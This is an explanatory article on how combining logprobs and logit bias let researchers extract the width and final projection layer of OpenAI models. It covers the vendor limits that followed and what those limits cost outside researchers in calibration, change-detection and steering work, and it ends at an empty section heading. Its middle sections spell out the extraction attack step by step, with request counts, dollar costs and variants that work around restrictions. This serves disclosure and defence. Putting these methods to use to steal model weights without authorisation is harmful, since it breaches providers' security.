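# Limits on logprobs and logit bias in commercial language model APIs, and their cost to outside research

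## How two API settings exposed a model's last layer

Most people and businesses that use a commercial language model reach it through an application programming interface (API). They send text to a company's servers and get the model's output back, while the model's parameters, or weights, stay with the company. Some of these APIs also offered two settings. One returned log probabilities, which give the likelihood of each word the model produced and of a few alternatives. The other, logit bias, let customers make chosen words more or less likely. In March 2024, a team from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, OpenAI and other institutions showed that customers could combine the two to recover the last layer of some OpenAI models for a few dollars. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) described this as the first attack to extract precise, nontrivial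 information from a production language model. OpenAI and Google responded by restricting the settings, which outside researchers had also been using to study models they could not download.

### Logits, log probabilities and logit bias

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

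Suppose a model has only three tokens, "cat", "dog" and "fish", with logits of 3, 1 and −1. Softmax takes the exponentials of the logits, 20.086, 2.718 and 0.368, and divides each by their sum, 23.172, which gives probabilities of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent. A log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of such a probability, so the three logprobs are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. Each logprob is its logit minus the same number, 3.14, so the logprobs are as far apart as the logits. Logits of 103, 101 and 99 would give the same probabilities, so logprobs show only the differences between logits, not their overall level.

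OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023) shows a typical use, in which a model sorts news headlines into categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with an orchestra, the model gives "Art" a logprob of −0.028, which is a probability of 97.23 percent, and "Sports" a logprob of −4.278, or 1.39 percent. A developer can use these probabilities to send doubtful cases to a human. At the time, the API returned logprobs for at most the five most likely tokens at each position.

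Logit bias acts earlier, before the softmax. The customer names a token and a number between −100 and 100, and the API adds the number to that token's logit. In OpenAI's example, a bias of −100 on "time" makes a model much less likely to finish "Once upon a" with that word.

### Why logits give away a model's width

A model computes its logits in its last layer, with a single matrix multiplication. The earlier layers condense the prompt into a list of numbers, the internal vector, whose length is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer is a grid of weights called the projection matrix, or W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies that token's row by the internal vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

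The table shows the consequence in a toy model with four tokens and a width of two. It lists each token's row of W and its logits for three prompts, with each prompt's internal vector in the heading.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, vector (2, 1) | Prompt 2, vector (1, 3) | Prompt 3, vector (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
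| D | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | −1 |

Someone who saw only the logits would soon notice that C's logit is always A's plus B's and D's is always A's minus B's, so two numbers fix all four. The logits for prompt 3 are also the sum of those for prompts 1 and 2. Any further prompt would give a combination of the first two columns, because four logits computed from two numbers can vary in only two independent ways. The number of independent columns is the table's rank, which here equals the model's width.

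Full-size models also have this constraint. The LLaMA models that Meta released in 2023 have 32,000 tokens but widths between 4,096 and 8,192, so their logit vectors lie in a subspace of at most 8,192 dimensions. Researchers have called this the softmax bottleneck since 2017. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found an approximate version of it in the logits for whole continuations, which the shape of the last layer alone does not explain.

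Computers round numbers, so in real data no column is ever exactly the sum of others, and a strict count would find as many independent columns as prompts. Computing singular values solves this problem. These measure how far a set of vectors extends in each of several perpendicular directions, from the longest to the shortest, and are zero for directions the vectors do not use. The toy table has singular values of 10.68, 2.43 and 0. If rounding had turned the 7 into 7.01, the last value would be about 0.003, still some 700 times smaller than the value before it. Carlini and colleagues therefore look for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next, and take its position as the width.

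They first tried this on models with public weights, where they could check the answer. One was Pythia-1.4B, which has 1.4 billion parameters and a width of 2,048. It belongs to a family of models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released for research in *Pythia*. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, every new logit vector added a new direction, and the singular values showed no drop. With more prompts, the number of sizeable singular values stopped growing. The sharpest drop came after value 2,047, one short of the true width. In a companion post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team attributes the error to normalisation, a rescaling step just before the last layer. The error matters little in practice, since engineers almost always choose widths that are multiples of a power of two.

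On five of the six open models, the method's estimate was within one of the true width. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it returned 757 instead of 768 because that model's internal vectors span only 757 dimensions at ordinary numerical precision.

### From the width to the matrix

The calculation that yields the singular values also yields their directions, which span the same space as the columns of W. An attacker who multiplies each direction by its singular value gets W times an unknown square matrix G, whose dimensions equal the model's width. In the paper's words, the attack recovers the layer "up to symmetries".

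The toy model shows why G stays unknown. Doubling the first entry in every row of W gives (2, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (2, −1). Halving the first entry of every internal vector gives (1, 1), (0.5, 3) and (1.5, 4). Together, these changes leave every logit in the table the same. Queries return only the product of W and an internal vector, so querying the model can't reveal which version it uses. Carlini and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity affects real transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Different weights can produce identical outputs, so nobody can recover W exactly from outputs alone. The researchers also show how to narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, which removes about half of the unknown numbers, but the procedure is too slow for large models.

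### Reading hidden logits through the API

All of this assumes the attacker can see a logit for every token, but no production API the team knew of allowed that. OpenAI's API returned only five logprobs out of a vocabulary of many thousands, so the team used logit bias to get the rest.

Let R be the most likely token after some prompt. The attacker sends the prompt with a large bias B on four other tokens, large enough to lift all four above every token without a bias. The top five now consist of those four and R, and the API returns a logprob for each. Write z for a token's original logit and y for the logprob that comes back. For the reference token, y_R = z_R − L, where L is the logarithm of the sum inside the softmax. For a biased token, y_i = z_i + B − L. The attacker does not know L, which changes with the bias, but it is the same in both equations and drops out when one is subtracted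 from the other:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

The paper mistakenly puts a minus sign before the B. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who discovered the same weakness at the same time, use a formula equivalent to the one with the plus in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The three-token example shows that the plus is correct. A bias of 10 on "fish" changes the logits from 3, 1 and −1 to 3, 1 and 9, and L becomes 9.003. The API then returns −6.003 for "cat" and −0.003 for "fish", a difference of −6. Adding 10 gives 4, the true gap between 3 and −1, whereas subtracting 10 would give −16.

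At four new tokens per request, covering a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 requests for a single prompt. Finding the model's width requires only a subset of these tokens, because the logits for any selection of tokens larger than the width have the same rank as the logits for the full vocabulary. For a model 2,048 wide, slightly more than 2,048 tokens for each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts is enough, which takes about a million requests.

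The team cut the cost further by getting more logprobs from each request. OpenAI charged by the token, and each request to gpt-3.5-turbo included about seven tokens of overhead in addition to the prompt and reply. The team gave one extra token a still larger bias, which made the model write it repeatedly. Each repetition added a token to the text, creating a new prompt, and the API returned the logprobs of the four tokens of interest every time. By the paper's cost formula, ten repetitions reduce the cost of one logit from 2.25 tokens to 0.45.

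The attack still works if the API returns only the top token's logprob and permits no bias except −1. In the three-token example, a bias of −1 on "dog" moves a little probability away from "dog" and raises the logprob of "cat" from −0.143 to −0.066. The attacker can calculate from the size of that rise that "dog" had a probability of 11.7 percent. This variant is much less precise and needs one request per logit instead of one for every four logits.

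Carlini and colleagues also developed attacks that use no logprobs. With sampling set so that the model always writes its top token, the attacker raises the bias on another token until the model writes that one instead. The bias needed to cause the switch equals the gap between the two logits. Their best version adjusts many tokens at once and needs 3.7 requests per logit, about fifteen times as many as the method with five logprobs. Every version of the attack therefore relied on logit bias, while access to logprobs greatly reduced the number of requests.

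### What the attack recovered

The team had noticed the underlying weakness in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised they could exploit it in production APIs. They built a working attack in November and notified the affected companies in December. The team obtained advance permission to test only five production models, all of them OpenAI's.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
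|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It had not previously confirmed the sizes of ada, babbage and babbage-002, but it had retired all three models by then, so publication did no harm. It asked the team not to disclose the widths of the two gpt-3.5 models, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's private confirmation for those.

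Carlini and colleagues recovered the full matrix for only two of the five models, ada and babbage, at a combined cost of under $20. One passage of their paper says both forms of the attack worked on all five, but the results table marks the matrix extraction as not carried out on the other three, to protect the weights. After they aligned the recovered weights with the real ones by solving for G, the typical error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix missed the true weights by about 0.02 on the open models. The team then deleted all data associated with the attack.

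The recovered logits also gave evidence of how each model normalises its internal vector. One common method, LayerNorm, removes a dimension from the vector, which shows up in the singular values once the average logit vector has been subtracted. Ada and babbage both showed this sign of LayerNorm.

### One layer only

The last layer is a small part of a model. It holds roughly 100 million of the 1.4 billion parameters in Pythia-1.4B, or about 7 percent, and under half a percent of the 65 billion in the largest LLaMA model of 2023. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* says the attack probably could not be extended to the whole model, at least not directly. The method depends on the last step being a plain multiplication. The earlier layers contain nonlinear operations, and even one of these invalidates the argument about rank.

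Later theory gives some reason to think that recovering the inner layers is a different kind of problem. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that queries alone can recover the weights of a single unit of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text. The proof assumes a simplified setting where the attacker feeds in arbitrary vectors and reads the unit's output directly, whereas a commercial API accepts only tokens and has many layers between the input and the output. The paper also proves that when several attention units run side by side, as they do in real models, different weights can give identical outputs, so the weights cannot be recovered without further assumptions.

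The width has proved easier to estimate. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated it without logit bias, using only the logprob of each token a model wrote. They used strange prompts that made the models' output highly varied, and sampled until the same large set of tokens had appeared after each of thousands of prompts. Across 32 open models, the estimates were off by 23 percent on average and exactly right in four cases. To get within 30 percent of the true width, the method used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack.

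## The security case for the limits, and what the companies changed

OpenAI and Google treat even a model's width as confidential. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 leaves out the model's size and architecture. Google's report on PaLM 2 does too, and PaLM 2 was also open to the attack. According to Carlini and colleagues, companies usually say they keep such details secret because training is expensive and they do not want to help competitors, and because a model is easier to attack when outsiders know more about it. Width is relevant to both concerns because it often rises with the total number of parameters.

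The recovered weights are worth less. In the largest LLaMA model, the last layer holds 262 million weights, or 0.4 percent of the total. An attacker who recovered it would still not know the matrix G, which has 67 million entries. Carlini and colleagues see "no immediate practical consequences" of learning this layer. They leave open whether such attacks threaten companies more than distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model to imitate another model's outputs.

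The security case therefore depends largely on what attackers might do next. Before 2024, exact extraction worked only on small, simple networks, and the team had judged it impractical for production models. The team now sees several ways to build on the attack. Someone who can read the last layer might learn how a company's fine-tuning service works by watching whether that layer changes. The uncertainty about G might also shrink. Companies typically store each weight of a large model in 4 or 8 bits, which allows only 16 or 256 values. Only one of the matrices that fit the recovered logits should have every entry drawn from such a small set of values. Finding it is computationally hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.

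Finlayson and colleagues had found the same weakness independently, so keeping the method secret would not have protected companies for long. Anthropic's API design protected its Claude models from the attack, because the API had never offered logit bias. Carlini and colleagues conclude that companies should design APIs with security in mind, even where a setting looks harmless.

### Defences and what they cost users

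The 2024 paper proposes eight defences, none of which removes logprobs entirely. Removing logprobs alone would not stop the attack, because some versions of it need only logit bias.

Removing logit bias would stop every version of the attack in the paper, but developers use the setting to constrain a model's output and to imitate fine-tuning without changing weights. A block-list, which lets customers ban tokens but not promote them, would preserve some of these uses. Carlini and colleagues expect it to prevent their attack too, although the list would have to be short. If customers could ban thousands of tokens and still read logprobs, they could ban the top five tokens to see the next five, and repeat this through the whole vocabulary.

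A milder option is to let customers use logprobs or logit bias, but not both in the same request. Honest customers lose only the combination, and the attack becomes about ten times as expensive.

Companies could also keep both settings and limit how much anyone learns from them. Adding enough random noise to the logits would prevent the attack, but it could make the model less useful to everyone. A more targeted option is a rate limit on logit-bias requests for each prompt, because an attacker needs at least as many logits per prompt as the model is wide. At five logits per request, a cap of about 400 requests would keep anyone below 2,048 logits. The company could not base the cap on the model's real width, because the cap would then reveal it. Attackers could also spread their requests over many accounts, so the company would have to store and pool all its customers' prompts, at some risk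 to their privacy. Another option is software that looks for suspicious patterns, but attackers have often evaded earlier systems of this kind.

The remaining two defences change the model. One splits the last layer in two, with a nonlinear step in between and an intermediate vector longer than the vocabulary. This breaks the simple relation between width and logits but requires many more weights. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the second of the two new layers would need more than a billion weights, about four times as many as the whole last layer of the largest LLaMA model, and for 100,000 tokens it would need more than 10 billion. The other defence requires fewer resources and disguises the width. The team added dimensions filled with random noise to GPT-2 Small, which made the model look 1,024 wide instead of 768. They kept the noise small enough to have little effect on the model's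 predictions.

### The changes of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI had restricted a combination of settings before, in 2023, when it stopped customers from using its API's echo option together with logprobs. Echo returned the customer's prompt along with the reply, so adding logprobs showed the probability the model assigned to each token of a text the customer had supplied. Each option remained available separately. Carlini and colleagues cite this restriction as a precedent for their own proposal but do not link it to their attack.

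OpenAI added logprobs to Chat Completions, the interface for its chat models, on 15 December 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The team sent out its warnings the same month. Google responded to the attack first, after a standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both chose the milder option and limited customers' ability to use logit bias and logprobs together, as Carlini and colleagues explain in their post. A company can do this without rejecting any requests by calculating the logprobs before it adds the bias, so that the bias no longer brings hidden tokens into the top five.

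These two changes are the only ones the team ties to its attack. OpenAI's changelog has no entry for the March 2024 change.

### How well the limits hold

The limits made the attack more expensive but still possible. Without logprobs, the best method needs about fifteen times as many requests and recovers each logit to 18 bits of precision instead of 23. If the cost rises tenfold, finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would cost about $8,000, and recovering its whole last layer about $80,000. A competitor could easily afford either. The number of requests might be a bigger obstacle. The original attack found this model's width in fewer than 40 million requests. Fifteen times that could be up to 600 million, which a company would have a good chance of noticing.

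Logprobs can reveal details of a model even without logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out the number format of a model's logits from a single request. In BF16, a compact format, all logits between 16 and 32 are multiples of 0.125. Logprobs differ from logits by a constant, so the researchers search for the constant that, when added back, makes all 20 numbers fit the spacing of one format. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used the more precise FP32 format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. The format is a minor secret, but a ban on combining logprobs with logit bias does not protect it, and would not prevent the rough estimates of width that Ellis and colleagues made from logprobs alone.

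An API that hides logprobs but keeps logit bias can still leak information about a model's logits. In October 2026, Chen and Gong showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that a model's choice of tokens can reveal even the overall level of its logits, which logprobs never show. The leak comes from rounding when the software adds the bias. They tested this on 11 public models and three widely used programs for running them, but not on commercial APIs. They also recovered the last layer of one small model from token choices alone, up to the same kind of ambiguity as in the 2024 attack. Their fix subtracts the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias. In their tests, this hid the overall level without changing which tokens the models chose, but the older method can still recover the differences between logits.

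Other settings could leak logits too. Carlini and colleagues mention temperature, a number by which the API divides all logits before the softmax. In the earlier three-token example, "cat" has a logit of 3 and "fish" a logit of −1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "cat" about 55 times for every "fish". A temperature of 2 halves the gap between the two logits, and the ratio drops to about 7. Anyone who counts enough replies can calculate the logits from such ratios.

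Several recent models no longer accept custom temperatures. OpenAI stopped allowing them for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to a developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, Anthropic disallowed custom temperatures and two other sampling settings for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's changelog does not present its change as a security measure, and the forum post gives no reason for Anthropic's.

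### The later withdrawal of logprobs

After March 2024, OpenAI's treatment of logprobs came to depend on whether a model reasons before it answers. Reasoning models write intermediate steps, mostly hidden from customers, before replying. One user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* notes that no reasoning model has offered logprobs since the first, o1-preview.

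| OpenAI model | Released in the API | Logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | May 2024, April 2025 | Yes |
| o1-preview to o4-mini | September 2024 to April 2025 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | November 2025 to March 2026 | Only with reasoning set to "none" |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Only with reasoning set to "none" |
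| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | Only with reasoning set to "none" |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | Not mentioned in the changelog |

The partial return began with GPT-5.1, which introduced the "none" setting. OpenAI did not announce that logprobs were back, and customers found out by trying. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, they reported that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 at first produced a server error for more than one. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 could return 20, but the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

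OpenAI made the rule official in *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove logprobs from their requests unless reasoning is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so they never return logprobs. OpenAI does not explain the rule. Protecting the last layer is unlikely to be the whole reason, because GPT-6 Luna returns logprobs with reasoning off but not with it on, and the last layer is presumably the same in both cases.

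The current status of logit bias is less clear. *openai chat completions*, an unofficial reference page, lists it as unsupported on reasoning models up to GPT-5.2. The same page lists logprobs as unsupported on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but customers have shown that this is not true in every case. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide does not include logit bias among the settings developers must remove.

Google first expanded access and then withdrew it. *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, shows that some customers had run into a daily cap on requests with logprobs. On 16 July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the official launch of logprobs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, with up to 20 alternatives per token. Dong, who works in developer relations at Google, recommended them for tasks such as flagging doubtful classifications and checking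 whether retrieved documents support an answer. The attack had been public for sixteen months by then, so Google evidently considered logprobs safe enough to offer.

Around 24 October 2025, the Gemini API stopped returning logprobs for the Gemini 2.5 models. Customers complained in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that they could find no announcement, though one customer still got logprobs through Vertex AI, a separate service. Customers later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that logprobs requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 on Vertex AI worked one day and failed the next.

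In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a customer posting as J_Kvt asked Google whether the missing logprobs were a bug or a decision. Google replied in August 2026 that the models were "WAI" (working as intended) and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". It gave no reason and did not say whether Gemini 4 would return them. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs for J_Kvt, although a customer in the earlier thread had reported that the 2.5 models had stopped.

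### Distillation as a possible motive

Distillation would give companies a reason to withhold logprobs even if nobody could extract any weights. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 60 percent and another 35 percent. A reply contains only one of them, so a competitor would need many replies to learn the split, whereas logprobs reveal it at once. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), a paper on making outputs harder to learn from, says that distillation gives companies an incentive to "hide token probabilities" and to summarise their models' reasoning. This argument about incentives does not show why any particular company acted.

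The companies have become more worried about distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that distillation can let malicious actors copy a model's abilities without its safety measures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs from US models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill in April 2026 to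 identify and punish foreign groups that extract the capabilities of US models.

Yet these accounts are mostly about text. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers, and that all three developers wanted its skill at coding or using tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of a summary. Neither Anthropic's statement nor Google's discussion of distillation mentions logprobs. Anthropic says it is developing API safeguards to make outputs less useful for distillation, but does not describe them.

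Concern about distillation could explain why OpenAI withholds logprobs only when a model is reasoning, since distillers most wanted the reasoning. It could also explain why Google began withdrawing logprobs in a year when it saw distillation attempts increase. Neither company has confirmed the connection, and there may be more ordinary explanations. Google gave one for its newer Interactions API, which also lacks logprobs. When a developer posting as LossFunctionary asked about the omission in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, Google replied that it had "streamlined" the interface to return only the model's single best answer.

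## What outside researchers lost

Finlayson and colleagues concluded that the weakness "may be more of a feature than a bug". They argued that a competitor gains little from knowing a model's width, because the training data, human feedback and engineering choices stay hidden. Customers, however, gain a way to check what a company is selling them. The worst harm they could identify was that methods of copying a model from its full outputs would become about 25 times cheaper to use on gpt-3.5-turbo.

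### A signature for each model

The check relies on the fixed pattern among a model's logits. In the earlier toy model with four tokens, C's logit always equals A's plus B's. If the company changes the hidden instructions it puts before each prompt, all four logits may change, but C's still equals A's plus B's because the last layer is the same. If the company retrains the model and C's row moves from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1), C's logit becomes 1.1 times A's logit plus B's logit, and a customer who had recorded the old pattern would notice.

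When the logits change but the pattern does not, Finlayson and colleagues therefore infer that the model has a new hidden prompt or that retraining left the last layer untouched. A change in the pattern suggests retraining that reached the last layer. The pattern also identifies a model. An output from one saved stage in the training of Pythia-70M, a small open model, fitted the last layer from that stage but not the last layers saved just before and after it. A company that suspected a rival of selling a stolen copy of its model could compare the two patterns, although a little extra training would disguise the copy.

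Their measurement of gpt-3.5-turbo shows how uncertain such evidence can be. From nearly 6,000 outputs collected in February 2024, they estimated a width of 4,600 to 4,650, but guessed that the true width was 4,096, a power of two. OpenAI's API sometimes returned different results for the same request, and each corrupted output can add a false dimension. With 504 corrupted outputs, a width of 4,096 would look like 4,600. But the true width could also be 4,608, which is the sum of two powers of two and lies within the measured range. OpenAI has not published the width.

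By their rough estimate, recording the pattern of a model this size costs about $500 with logprobs for biased tokens and about $16,000 without logprobs. OpenAI's March 2024 change made the cheaper method impossible.

Some researchers learned of that change only when their code failed. OpenAI had emailed some customers but made no public announcement. One researcher had been testing whether a model could infer an essay writer's sex or sexuality from the text, using logit bias to get the possible answers into the returned logprobs. The researcher complained that the change seemed mainly to make some research much harder, and had heard of no attempt to steal weights that it would have stopped. On reflection, the researcher partly endorsed the decision to disclose the attack and mostly blamed OpenAI's silence. The experiments could continue because the possible answers were nearly always among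 the top few tokens, even without logit bias.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its probabilities imply. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It assigns 95 percent probability to 100 of its answers and gets 80 of them right. It assigns 60 percent to the other 100 and gets 60 right. Its confidence is 15 points too high in the first group and exact in the second, an average error of 7.5 points. A second model assigns 70 percent to all 200 answers and gets 140 right, so it has no calibration error. A researcher who saw only the answers would count 140 correct for both models and could not tell which one was overconfident.

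People using a model for medical diagnosis, for example, would need to know how far to trust its first suggestion, as Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* Most methods for estimating a model's confidence use its output probabilities. Without logprobs, a researcher can estimate these by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this is expensive. Measuring a probability of 95 percent with a standard error of 2 points takes about 120 requests, while a single request with logprobs returns it directly.

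It is cheaper to ask the model how confident it is. Earlier studies found that models overstated their confidence and favoured round numbers. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) tested whether better prompts could fix this when models grade other models' work. Hsiao warned each model that it had been overconfident before, and told it to argue for both "true" and "false" before giving a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. Ten leading models used these prompts to judge whether texts were faithful to their sources, across 2,700 examples. All ten had lower calibration error than with a plainer prompt. The error fell from 9.1 to 3.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 13.1 to 11.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points for the five older models and rose by 0.7 for the five newer ones.

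Hsiao could compare stated confidence with logprobs only on OpenAI's models, because Claude has never returned logprobs and Google had withdrawn them from its newest models. The comparison tested how well each score kept agreeing with human ratings of summaries as the rating criteria became more subjective. Logprobs did better on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and stated confidence did better on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This is useful evidence for people who use models as graders, but it covers only four models and doesn't measure calibration. Stated confidence also doesn't reveal the underlying probabilities. A model cannot read its own output probabilities, as Michaelov and colleagues note, so its stated confidence is not guaranteed to match them.

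Logit bias lets researchers test a model's probabilities without seeing logprobs. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026), Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues ask a model each yes/no question once, with a bias on "yes". To test whether "yes" has a probability of at least 80 percent, they lower its logit by 1.386, the natural logarithm of 80/20. If the model still answers "yes", the probability was at least 80 percent.

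The researchers use different thresholds for different questions. Suppose the model's probability for "yes" is above 90 percent for half of one random group of questions, and above 99 percent for none of another random group. Then about half of the model's probabilities for "yes" lie between 90 and 99 percent. Because the researchers know the correct answers, they can estimate how often "yes" was right in that range without learning the exact probability for any question.

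They tested the method on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, hiding the probabilities to imitate a restricted API. In one test, they corrected the models' confidence by finding the best temperature. In the example above, a temperature of 2.12 would turn the overconfident 95 percent into 80 percent. With one request for each of 1,024 questions, the method achieved over 98 percent of the improvement that full probabilities allowed. Reconstructing each probability through repeated requests, as in the 2024 attack, took five or six requests per question to do about as well.

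Measuring the calibration error is harder. According to the paper's upper bounds, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as many questions if researchers can see full probabilities, but about 316 times as many if they see only one-bit answers. The method also works only on questions with two possible answers and requires logit bias, which Claude's API has never offered. A customer can use the corrected temperature on a closed model only if its API accepts a temperature setting, and GPT-6 Astra's does not.

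### Detecting silent changes

Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). Such changes in a model's responses can break a customer's software or make an experiment impossible to repeat.

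Logprobs make monitoring very cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and request one token with its logprobs. The logprobs vary slightly between requests, so the researchers average them over several requests and test whether the averages have changed since the last period. They tried this on 290 altered versions of five open models, some altered by as little as one step of fine-tuning. The table compares their method with two that use only text. The detection score, or AUC, is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

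| Method | What it uses | Detection score (95% interval) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Text comparison | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Logprob tracking clearly detects more than text comparison. Its advantage over the algebra test is less certain because the intervals overlap, but it costs less than 1/2,000 as much.

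On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 API providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23 percent) returned logprobs. Researchers monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to share details, so the detections remain unconfirmed.

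The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues detects changes in a model using only the text of its replies. It uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At a very low temperature, even a tiny change in the model breaks the tie. At a temperature of 0.001, for example, a gap of 0.01 between two logits becomes a gap of 10, and the model picks the higher one about 22,000 times as often as the other. To find such prompts, the researchers send many short random inputs three times each and keep those that produce different first tokens. This takes fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial APIs. The researchers later repeat the chosen prompts and check whether the mix of answers has changed.

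On the same set of altered models, this method performed about as well as logprob tracking and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. The team also tried it on 131 endpoints. However, it costs somewhat more than logprob tracking, and it depends on a low temperature, so it would lose much of its sensitivity on models that do not accept a custom temperature. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin still asks providers to return logprobs, especially for open-weight models and those behind the frontier, where theft is not a threat.

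Both methods show that something has changed but not what. Telling whether the cause was a new hidden prompt or retraining requires the fuller logits that Finlayson and colleagues used.

### Steering a model through its logits

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so outsiders cannot do it to a closed model themselves. Proxy-tuning imitates the result by changing the logits. A researcher fine-tunes a small open model, subtracts its logits before tuning from its logits after tuning, and adds the difference to the large closed model's logits at every token.

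Suppose the large model gives "cat", "dog" and "fish" logits of 3, 1 and −1, and tuning raised the small model's logit for "dog" by 3 while leaving the other two unchanged. Adding that change to the large model's logits gives 3, 4 and −1, which raises the probability of "dog" from 12 to 73 percent without changing the large model's weights.

Emulated fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic to combine a large model's initial training with a small model's fine-tuning, or the reverse. Researchers can then see which abilities come from each stage.

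Both methods ideally use the large model's logits for the whole vocabulary. If an API returns 20 logprobs, a researcher can apply the shift to those 20 tokens, choose one, add it to the text and send the next request. Logit bias allows proxy-tuning without any logprobs, because the API adds the shift before the model chooses a token. The March 2024 restriction did not prevent this, because the bias still affects the output. Either way, the researcher needs a separate request for every token and a small model that divides text into the same tokens.

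Reasoning models are a greater obstacle, because a researcher cannot steer their hidden reasoning steps one token at a time. Emulated fine-tuning also needs a large base model, but companies mostly sell the fine-tuned version. Some companies offer a fine-tuning service, which lets researchers train a closed model on their own examples and study how its replies change, but the company keeps the weights.

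### Interpretability and the study of outputs

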